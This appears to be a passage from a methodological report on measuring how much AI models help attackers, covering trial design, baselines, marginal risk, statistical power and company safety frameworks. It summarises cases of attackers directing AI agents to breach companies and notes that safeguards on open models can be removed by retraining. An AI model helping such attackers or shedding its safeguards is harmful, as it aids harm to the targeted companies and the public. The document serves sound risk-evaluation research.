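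The argument from timing fits biology better, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work and notice when it goes wrong. PhD-level biologists have already written much better protocols with AI than without it. Testing people with partial training, such as graduate students who lack one technique, would be more useful for early warning than another trial with complete beginners.

Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. A researcher three years out of a PhD and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts. One solution is to test each person with and without AI, with half using AI first, as the study of novices on biology tests did. But the two tasks have to be equally difficult, and people may use what they learned from AI in the first task on the second.

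### People who give up

Active Site paid its participants by the hour and gave them fixed sessions. A determined attacker might work long hours for months, while a casual one might quit within days. The uplift a study finds can depend on which kind of attacker its participants resemble, because AI may help partly by keeping people from giving up.

Suppose 10% of casual attackers keep going without AI and 30% keep going with it. With or without AI, 10% of those who keep going succeed. The success rate among everyone who starts is then 1% without AI and 3% with it, so AI triples it. Researchers who paid every participant to stay would find a 10% success rate in both groups and report no uplift. That would be correct for fanatics who never quit, but wrong for casual attackers, because it leaves out AI's effect on how many keep going.

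Active Site's trial found little sign that AI made people more persistent. The two groups had equally good attendance and reported similar effort and frustration. But people paid by the hour have a reason to turn up even after they have stopped trying, so attendance is a poor measure of persistence. The AI group was more likely to start tasks, which could mean that AI encouraged people or just made the first steps easier.

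A bonus for finishing would make participants more like determined attackers. Researchers could study casual attackers by letting participants stop whenever they liked without losing pay, and recording when they stopped.

### Judging skill after AI has helped

Real attackers and competitive hackers are often better motivated than paid volunteers, but evidence about them has other weaknesses. Hack The Box held a three-day contest in November 2025 in which 120 teams used AI agents supervised by people and 958 did not. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the others.

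Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* presents a "controlled comparison" of teams with and without AI, but the teams were not randomly assigned to use it, so the AI teams may have been more skilled to begin with. The company also sells cybersecurity training, which the report recommends.

The apparent benefit for stronger teams depended on the outcome variable:

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed gain with AI |
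|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

Among the best teams, AI's advantage shrank when measured by solve rate but grew when measured by speed. Part of the shrinkage occurred because solve rates can't exceed 100%. If a human team solves 60% of the challenges, an AI team can solve at most 1.67 times as many. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team.

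The 3.2 is also an average of the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solved would count as a fivefold advantage. Among teams that solved anything, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of only 1.7.

Hack The Box grouped teams by their final ranking in the contest rather than by their prior skill. If AI lifted a mediocre team into the top 5%, the team counted as elite. These results therefore can't show whether AI helps experts more than novices. Grouping the teams by their results in an earlier contest without AI would have been much more informative.

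A case from June 2026 has no comparison group. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS, is the original investigation of an attacker who ran AI agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner found the attacker's files and passed them to OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions documenting breaches of at least 14 companies.

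The attacker often gave Claude vague instructions and left it to find weaknesses, write code and collect data. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the logs contained no confirmation that he made any money. He also carelessly asked Claude to edit his résumé, which included his full name.

The case is good evidence that somebody who appears to have little skill can use AI agents to break into companies. We can't calculate a success rate from it, because the 14 breaches could have come from 20 targets or 5,000, and nobody knows how many similar people tried and failed. The logs also don't show what this attacker could have done without AI.

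Other reports suggest he wasn't unique. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) covers a study in which Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, found hackers of all skill levels using AI. Talos worked from logs that hackers had accidentally exposed, so its sample probably leaves out many careful hackers.

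An attacker's skill is also hard to judge from what they type. OALABS took the vague prompts as a sign of inexperience, but an expert might write equally short ones if the agent could fill in the rest. The mistake with the résumé makes inexperience more likely in this case, though expert programmers can be careless too.

The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that skill was only weakly related to risk among banned users, with a correlation of 0.28. Guru and colleagues had Claude grade each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools. If those grades were inaccurate, the true correlation could be higher. For example, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.28 if the grades correlated at 0.56 with real skill and their errors were random.

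Judging how skilled real attackers are without AI will probably get harder. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. Trials have an advantage because researchers can test participants' skill before giving anyone AI.

### Describing the attacker in advance

AI companies' safety policies are often vague about which attackers they cover. Zhang (2026) compared 12 of them in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Magic's policy described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Amazon's policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons referred only to "a non-subject matter expert", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe the attackers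 at all.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. One of the worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology. On the same scales, the novices in Active Site's trial would come out roughly like this:

| Attribute | Active Site's novices | Zhang's graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Tier 1 of 5 (uses ordinary chatbots) | Tier 2 of 5 |
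| Knowledge of the field | Tier 1 or 2 of 5 | Tier 3 of 5 (can plan an approach) |
| Organisation | Tier 1 of 5 (works alone) | Tier 1 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Tier 2 of 4 (access to a proper laboratory) | Tier 2 of 4 |
| Money | Hard to place, since staff supplied the materials | Tier 1 of 5 (under $1,000) |
| Time | Tier 4 of 5 (one to six months) | Tier 4 of 5 |

The profiles match on organisation, infrastructure and time, and the biggest clear difference is in knowledge. This matters because Zhang thinks this attacker would need AI more for planning and logistics than for missing facts, and therefore recommends testing such a case with PhD-level participants and planning tasks. We can learn little about this attacker from Active Site's result, even though the working conditions are similar.

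Active Site's participants had a beginner's knowledge but worked in a well-equipped laboratory, which few real beginners could get into. RAND's hacking trial lasted eight hours, which puts its participants in the lowest tier for time. Real attackers often take much longer. Zhang cites data on 272 American terrorism cases, at least a quarter of which took more than 95 days to prepare.

Zhang wants companies to publish an attacker profile before they test a model, much as Active Site registered its primary outcome. This would stop a company that finds little uplift among beginners from deciding afterwards that beginners were the only attackers it was worried about.

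However, the tiers need clearer boundaries. Zhang puts the graduate researcher in the second tier for skill with AI, but describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which fits the lowest tier. Zhang also puts a criminal gang with "intermediate" skill in the "advanced" tier. If the scale's designer can misplace an attacker by one tier, two companies could easily rate the same attacker differently.

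The six attributes do not include intent. A profile can specify which people a result applies to, but not how many of them exist or would attack. The dispute over novices and experts depends on those numbers, which would have to come from research on terrorism and crime.

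## What should AI-assisted attackers be compared with?

After choosing which attackers to study, researchers still have to decide what those attackers would use if they didn't have the AI. In a hypothetical example, novices have an 18% chance of completing an attack with a newly released model. The invented success rates below show how much the result depends on the alternative.

| Alternative | Success rate | Difference | What the comparison can tell us |
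|---|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | 5% | +13 points | How much AI as a whole has added |
| The internet as it now is, with AI built into search | 8% | +10 points | How much more an attacker gets by opening a chatbot |
| The best model that anyone can already download | 14% | +4 points | How much this release adds to what attackers can already get |
| The developer's previous model | 16% | +2 points | How much the upgrade added |
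| The same people before they adopted AI | 4% | +14 points | How much changed after they adopted it, for whatever reason |
| A hired expert | 25% | −7 points | Whether AI can replace hired help |
| The AI working alone | 12% | +6 points | How much the people contribute |

All of these figures could be accurate at once, so the developer could correctly announce an uplift of two percentage points while a critic correctly announced 13.

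### Choosing among the baselines

Active Site and RAND both compared AI users with people who had no AI. This baseline suits claims about AI's total effect. It also stays the same over time, so comparing the results of a 2025 trial and a 2030 trial would show whether the total effect had grown. But real attackers can already get other AI models, so using a baseline of no AI exaggerates what one more model would give them.

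Search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group that uses ordinary search gets some help from AI. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that every control group has some technology, and that people stop calling a tool AI once they are used to it. Programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants. A comparison with today's internet shows what a chatbot adds to it. But if search engines improve, the chatbot's measured uplift will fall, even though attackers can do as much as before.

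The most relevant comparison for a decision about releasing a model is usually the best model that attackers can already get. A fair test would give the control group that model with its safeguards removed, because people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing.

A comparison with the developer's previous model supports only a claim about the upgrade. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, cite AISI's 2024 test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. Such a test can reveal sudden jumps, but a small difference may only mean that the previous model was already dangerous.

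A criminal gang can realistically hire a programmer instead of using AI. Somebody planning mass murder would find it harder to hire help, since most experts would refuse and some would call the police. If only one in ten attackers could find a willing expert, the average success rate without the new model would be 7% (25% for those with an expert and 5% for the rest). Compared with that average, the model would raise the success rate by 11 percentage points instead of lowering it by seven.

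In the last row of the table, both sides have AI, so the comparison measures what people add to it. Evaluators also compare AI working alone with unaided people, which shows whether AI could replace them. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the human side of such comparisons needs more rigour and transparency. If the people are badly chosen or have too little time, the AI will look better than it is.

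### Marginal risk and open models

A model's marginal risk is the extra risk it creates compared with some baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for open models around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run it. After that, the developer can't recall the model, reliably monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards.

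Researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues observed that the same information was already on the internet, so the models' answers alone did not show that releasing them had added any risk. They proposed six steps for finding out:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
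2. Establish how much risk of this kind exists without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences, such as spam filters and laws, deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse, including Musser's, and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not conclude that the six were wrong. An incomplete analysis can't show that the risk is small, either.

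The framework does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and there were already victims.

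The judgement about software flaws was made in February 2024 on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. It needs redoing now that attackers have automated systems for turning software updates into attacks. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences changed. They also warned that their framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover threats nobody has thought of.

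*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally supports using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but argues for measuring it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also finds the baseline unclear, since "current AI" could include a company's own models or only its competitors'. If companies could also include models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could justify recklessness by predicting that the others would be reckless.

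A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing open models with existing tools and with closed models, but it notes that most evaluations do not make these comparisons systematically, and that users can weaken a model's safeguards after release by training it further. The model that attackers use a year later may therefore be more dangerous than the one the developer tested.

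### Ten small steps

Suppose attackers succeed ten times in every 1,000 attempts. A developer then releases ten models in a row, each of which raises the success rate by 10% over the one before:

| Model | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Gain over the previous model | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 16.1 | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 25.9 | 10% | 159% |

Ten successive release reports could each truthfully describe a gain of 10%, even though attackers would end up succeeding about 2.6 times as often as at the start. The absolute gains also grow, from one extra success per 1,000 attempts with the first model to 2.4 with the tenth. If researchers tested each model only against the previous one, in trials of ordinary size, they could easily get ten null results in a row.

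The same thing can happen when several developers each compare their new model with the best one already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this practice could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. It objects most strongly to developers who justify each open release by comparing it with their own previous one.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant, and it recommends that they specify. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study called the slow shift in baselines a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

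Developers could avoid the problem by publishing both the gain since the last model and the gain since a fixed date, and by setting a limit on the second. Multiplying the results of successive trials would give a poor estimate of the gain since the fixed date, because the errors compound. If each of the ten ratios had a standard error of about 10%, and the errors were independent, their product of 2.6 would have a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 4.8. An occasional trial against the fixed baseline would be much more reliable.

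### How developers treat competitors' models

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, the policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

| Developer and version | How other models or tools can affect the decision |
|---|---|
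| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it |
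| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools and information, including open models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Under the clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet Californian and European rules, overlaps with the earlier framework.

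*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts Google DeepMind's clause as a weakening because it found no such provision in the February 2025 version. Williams and colleagues think that version already contained the idea, in a line that made Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols depend partly on what other organisations did.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and version 3 removed the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" and provides for regular Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the reports' aim as complete candour about the overall risk, including cases in which a model is dangerous but adds little to what competitors' models already make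 possible. Such a report would give readers the two figures they need, the overall risk and how much the model adds to it.

The argument for looking at competitors is reasonable but limited. If an equally capable model is free to download, strict safeguards on another model may be a heavy burden and protect few people. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre where Williams works, argues that honesty about such constraints is better than promises that a company won't keep. But it also raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

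Williams and colleagues point out that weaker safeguards leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about a competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. Suppose safeguards on a famous model stop 100 would-be attackers, and only 40 of them know about an equally capable, unprotected model and could get it running. If the famous model's developer drops its safeguards because the capability is "already available", the other 60 attackers gain access to that capability too.

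Developers may also misjudge their competitors. They can't see all of a competitor's safeguards, and public test results can exaggerate what its model can do. Both errors would make weaker safeguards look more acceptable than they are.

Meta's test also has a problem when either of two models could enable the same attack. The attack would still be possible without one of them, so neither model would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold all five owners liable.

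### What counts as having AI?

Researchers have to define the AI side of the comparison as carefully as the baseline. "With AI" could mean an hour with a public chatbot that refuses to answer dangerous questions, or a month with an agent that has no safeguards and runs commands itself.

Suppose 5% of people complete a task without AI, 6% with a safeguarded model, and 20% with the same model without safeguards. A trial of the safeguarded model would probably produce a null result, but that result would apply only to the public product. If a fifth of attackers could get around the safeguards, the average success rate would rise to 8.8%. If somebody stole the weights and removed the safeguards, it could reach 20%.

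A trial with the safeguards off has the opposite weakness, since it exaggerates what most users could get from the public product. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* therefore argues that companies should test their models both with and without safeguards, and finds that they rarely do.

The kind of tool matters just as much, and so do training and time. In RAND's study, an agent solved the hacking challenges that nearly all the chatbot users had failed. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI might show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can train participants beforehand, recruit people who already use AI well, or measure participants' skill with AI and adjust for it.

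Published results often leave these details out. Another interviewee complained that developers' reports on their models make it hard to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan.

### Control groups that use AI and models that change

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025. Seven of the 16 studies the researchers discussed looked at whether AI could help attackers cause severe harm. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews may not cover problems that arise in companies' own trials.

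People in the control group may use AI anyway. In a drug trial, patients on the placebo usually can't get the drug, but anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's rate becomes 15%. The measured uplift is then 15 percentage points instead of 20.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how many people broke the rules:

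effect of using AI = difference between the groups ÷ (share of the AI group who used AI − share of the control group who did)

Here that is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 20 points. The formula assumes that being in the AI group affects success only through the use of AI, and it gives the effect for people who follow the rules. To find out how many people cheated, researchers can monitor participants' computers or let participants admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. They can also make cheating harder by blocking AI sites or handing out restricted laptops.

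Some interviewees suggested removing participants who cheated from the data, but this can create a new bias. If the most determined people cheat, removing them leaves a less determined control group and exaggerates the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis and using a correction like the one above as a check.

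Models can also change during a study. A researcher preparing a hacking trial told Paskov and colleagues that publicly available models could run code and install tools, but that the same model later began refusing far more often. The researcher no longer had access to the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at the same point in their work, the comparison between groups is still fair, though it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants start in different months, some get a more helpful model than others. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends.

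### A template for the result

The same guidelines' template for reporting a result includes the people, task, AI access, effect size, comparison and period, and ends with a statement of where the result might not apply.

A claim based on RAND's result for the easiest attack chain could end with a warning that agents, unprotected models or longer attacks might change the result. RAND's retest four weeks later showed why this warning matters.

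The template has no separate entries for safeguards, training or the type of tool, so researchers need to include them in the description of AI access.

### Comparisons for real attacks

When a trial is impossible, as it is with working criminals, the guidelines recommend using the strongest available quasi-experiment and stating the assumptions it depends on. A quasi-experiment is a comparison that imitates random assignment by using events the researchers don't control.

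A before-and-after comparison, like the one for the propaganda site DCWeekly, can't separate the effect of AI from whatever else changed at the time. Adding a similar operation without AI helps. Suppose a gang has ten victims a month before it adopts AI and 25 afterwards, while a similar gang without AI goes from ten to 16 over the same period:

effect of AI = (25 − 10) − (16 − 10) = 9 victims a month

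Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both gangs would have grown by the same amount if neither had adopted AI. Researchers can check whether the gangs grew by similar amounts before one adopted AI, but an ambitious gang might adopt AI just as it was about to expand for other reasons. Comparing a dozen gangs that adopted AI with a dozen that didn't would be more convincing than comparing one of each.

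Staggered adoption, in which operators take up AI at different times, provides several such comparisons. Imagine three similar operations:

| Period | Using AI | Not yet using AI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | None | A, B and C |
| April to June | A | B and C |
| July to September | A and B | C |

If A's output jumps in April and B's jumps in July, while C's stays flat, a general rise in activity is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected all three at once. Researchers should compare B's July jump with C's output rather than A's, because A may still be getting better at using AI, which would make B's gain look too small.

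The comparison is most reliable when something other than the attackers' own plans determines when they get AI. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues saw phased product launches as an opportunity for such a comparison. Companies often can't give everyone a new model at once, so they release it to some countries or groups of customers first. If the order is unrelated to users' skill or motivation, those still waiting make a good comparison group. This is harder with attackers, because they can hide their location or use another company's model while they wait.

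Researchers also need to know when each operator adopted AI, and guessing the date from the operator's posts can create a false effect. Suppose an AI-text detector wrongly flags one human-written post in 500. An operator that never uses AI has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a month with 100 posts, and an 86% chance in a month with 1,000. If researchers date adoption from the first alarm, they will tend to pick a busy month, and AI will seem to have caused the increase in posts.

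AI companies' records are a better source for these dates, since they show when an operation's members first used an account to ask for help. Platforms know how much the operation posted each week. If AI companies and platforms combined their data on a dozen operations, researchers could estimate how output changed after each one began using a particular company's model. They would still have to find out what the operators had used before, because some of them may have switched from another AI.

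## How large an effect could a null result miss?

A study can have the right outcome variable, attackers and baseline and still produce a null result (no statistically significant difference between groups) because it had too few participants. Such a result doesn't show that AI makes no difference, since a study that small could often miss real uplift.

To judge a null result, we need to know the study's statistical power, which is the probability of a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. A statement of power has to include the effect size, because the same study can have excellent power to detect a tenfold increase and almost none to detect a 20% increase.

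### What the laboratory trial could detect

In Active Site's laboratory trial, five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed the core tasks. How high would the AI group's true completion rate have to be for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of a significant result? A standard approximation is:

gap needed = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) ÷ n]

Here p₀ is the completion rate without AI, p₁ is the rate with AI, and n is the number of people in each group. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the gap varies by chance. In a one-sided 5% test, the observed gap must exceed 1.645 standard errors to be significant. A true gap of exactly 1.645 standard errors would reach significance only half the time, so we add another 0.842 to raise that to 80%.

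Since p₁ affects both sides, we try values until they match. They match at 20%:

gap needed = 2.487 × √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 76] ≈ 0.134

AI would have had to triple the completion rate, from 6.6% to 20% (a rise of 13.4 percentage points), for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues similarly estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing (a completion rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance if it tripled them (about 17%).

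The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had planned. They expected 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that gap. But they had assumed that 58.5% of the control group would succeed at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production, and only 18% and 12% did. From a starting point of 6.6%, the relative gain they planned for, a factor of 2.15, would raise the completion rate to about 14%, and the trial would have detected that slightly less than half the time.

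### Showing that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that AI makes no difference. An equivalence test instead checks the assumption that the effect is at least as large as some limit. Researchers conclude that the effect is smaller only if the data contradict that assumption.

Before they see the data, researchers should set the limit at the smallest uplift that would change a decision. A full equivalence test checks that AI neither helps nor hinders by more than this limit. To claim little uplift, researchers only need to rule out help above the limit, so they can check whether the one-sided 95% upper bound for the effect falls below it.

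Suppose a government would act only if AI multiplied the completion rate by 1.5 or more. If AI truly makes no difference, how many people would a trial need for an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below 1.5?

n per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [2(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ (ln 1.5)²

n per group = 6.18 × 28.4 ÷ 0.164 ≈ 1,070

Here p is the completion rate in both groups, again five in 76, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns a ratio into a difference. The trial would need about 2,140 people, 14 times as many as Active Site recruited. At Active Site's spending per participant, it would cost about $27 million.

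The number depends on the limit and on how many people succeed without AI:

| Uplift to rule out | People per group if 6.6% succeed without AI | People per group if 30% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 5,280 | 870 |
| 1.5 times | 1,070 | 180 |
| 2 times | 370 | 60 |

Easier tasks make smaller trials possible, though success at an easier task is usually a weaker proxy for a completed attack. In cell culture, where 55% of the control group succeeded, about 60 people per group would be enough to rule out an uplift of 1.5 times if AI made no difference. Active Site had more people than that, but its AI group did better than its control group, so the upper bound on the uplift is about 1.54 times. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out an uplift of 1.5 times.

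For the core sequence, the upper end of the trial's 95% interval was 2.62. Someone who had decided in advance that only a tripling mattered could therefore cite the trial as evidence of little uplift, but someone worried about a doubling could not. The limit has to be set before anyone sees the interval, because someone who picks it afterwards can make the same data reassuring or inconclusive.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

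Running many tests creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. If AI has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% with four independent tests, as in Active Site's secondary outcomes, and 92% (1 − 0.95^50) with 50. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 tests a result needs a P value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. An effect that a single one-sided test would detect 80% of the time would pass the stricter threshold only about 27% of the time.

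OpenAI used this correction in its 2024 study of whether GPT-4 helped experts and students with written tasks about biological threats. The study tested five measures on five tasks for each of the two groups, and none of the 50 comparisons was significant after correction. According to a footnote, the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy and not applied the correction.

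Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction had turned a significant result into a null one. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who run many tests without a clear hypothesis and report whatever turns up. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and a single test of pooled accuracy would have answered it. Marcus guessed that the mistake was accidental. He also objected that nobody can prove a null hypothesis, least of all with 25 people in each condition.

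Marcus is right that if accuracy was the question, also testing innovation and self-rated difficulty shouldn't weaken the evidence about accuracy. But OpenAI listed five outcome measures without naming one as primary. Accuracy looks like the natural choice, but completeness or time could also have been presented that way if it had shown the strongest result. Registering total accuracy as the primary outcome beforehand would have resolved this problem, and Marcus called for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test.

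Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high-score threshold on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. A gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to guard against picking out one striking task from several. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better by this measure on all five tasks, and compared this to getting five tails in a row, a one in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include more able people, it would tend to lead on every task. Five leads are therefore less surprising than five tails.

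OpenAI does not seem to have replied to Marcus directly, though it had already conceded much of his argument in its original report. The company wrote that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". It also warned that common statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, even though missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. Despite the null result, it thought that the research version of GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats.

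Reviewing the dispute in March 2024, Walsh observed that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. For example, if a one-sided test gave a P value of 0.05, the same difference with four times as many participants would give about 0.0005. That would pass even the corrected threshold, though the gain in accuracy would be no larger and no more dangerous.

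### Amazon's stricter rule

Amazon tried to settle such questions in advance with a written decision rule, which it tested in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026. The study had 527 participants and covered four weapon domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They wrote attack plans, which nobody carried out, in one of three groups:

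| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan using a search engine | Revised the plan with AI |
| Control | Wrote a plan using a search engine | Did not take part |
| AI from the start | Wrote a plan with AI | Did not take part |

This let Amazon measure two kinds of uplift. To study planning from scratch, it compared the plans of people who had AI from the start with everyone else's first-day plans. To study revision, it compared the crossover group's second-day plans with their own first-day plans. A panel of 67 experts rated the plans on qualities such as technical accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing who had used AI.

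Under Amazon's rule, AI provides material uplift in a domain if the gain on any one of these scores is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain must meet both conditions for planning from scratch and again for revising.

Only the radiological domain met the rule. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

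The experts also judged whether the model's instruction was as good as an expert teacher's. They rated it expert-level or better in 19% of AI-assisted biological plans, 26% of nuclear, 68% of radiological and 69% of chemical ones. Amazon did not apply this rating to plans written without AI, so it measures the quality of the model's instruction but not how much that instruction added to a search engine. The figures are therefore consistent with the finding of no material uplift in three domains.

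Still, the rule could easily miss a real effect. Suppose AI helps with both planning and revising, and each comparison has 60% power. If they are independent, the chance that both succeed is:

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

A study with these odds would miss the effect nearly two times in three. Each comparison would need about 89% power for the study to have an 80% chance of passing both.

Requiring the observed gain to reach 10% of the scale makes this worse. If AI's true effect is exactly 10%, the observed gain will fall short about half the time, however many people take part. With two independent comparisons, at least one would fall short about 75% of the time.

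Amazon's actual odds of detecting a real effect were probably better than these. Both comparisons use the crossover group's first-day plans, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The rule also requires only one of many scores to pass, so a real effect could be detected in several ways.

Amazon uses a strict rule because it wants confidence that a positive finding reflects substantially better plans "rather than statistical noise". With four domains and dozens of scores, a loose rule would often produce false alarms. But the Bonferroni correction already guards against that, and also requiring uplift in both modes can hide real uplift, because an attacker can choose whichever mode works better. In at least one domain, Amazon found statistically significant changes in opposite directions for the two modes. If AI improves new plans but makes revised ones worse, attackers can use it to write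 new plans, yet the result would still count as no material uplift. Testing each mode separately, with a correction for running two tests, would avoid this.

For some scores, the 10% requirement was impossible to meet. Technical experts gave AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon as intended, so AI can't have added ten percentage points, even if the chance without it was zero. A rise from 1% to 7% would not have counted as material on that score, although accuracy or completeness could still have triggered the rule. For unlikely outcomes, a limit on the ratio or a smaller absolute limit would make more sense.

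The revision comparison could exaggerate uplift because nobody revised a plan without AI. The crossover group had a second four-hour session, so its plans might have improved just because people had more time. Asking half of the control group to return and revise with a search engine would show how much of the gain came from AI.

### Where should the limit come from?

Amazon's 10% is a number that others can criticise, but most companies' safety policies don't give one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, examined 12 of these policies. It found that most set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on whether they state capability thresholds in numbers.

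SaferAI assessed the published policies of 12 companies, and none defined the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Companies may have more precise limits internally, but outsiders still can't check whether a null result rules out the uplift that a company promised to act on.

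A better way to set the limit is to start with harm and work backwards:

smallest rise in success rate that matters = extra harm tolerated per year ÷ (attempts per year × harm per success)

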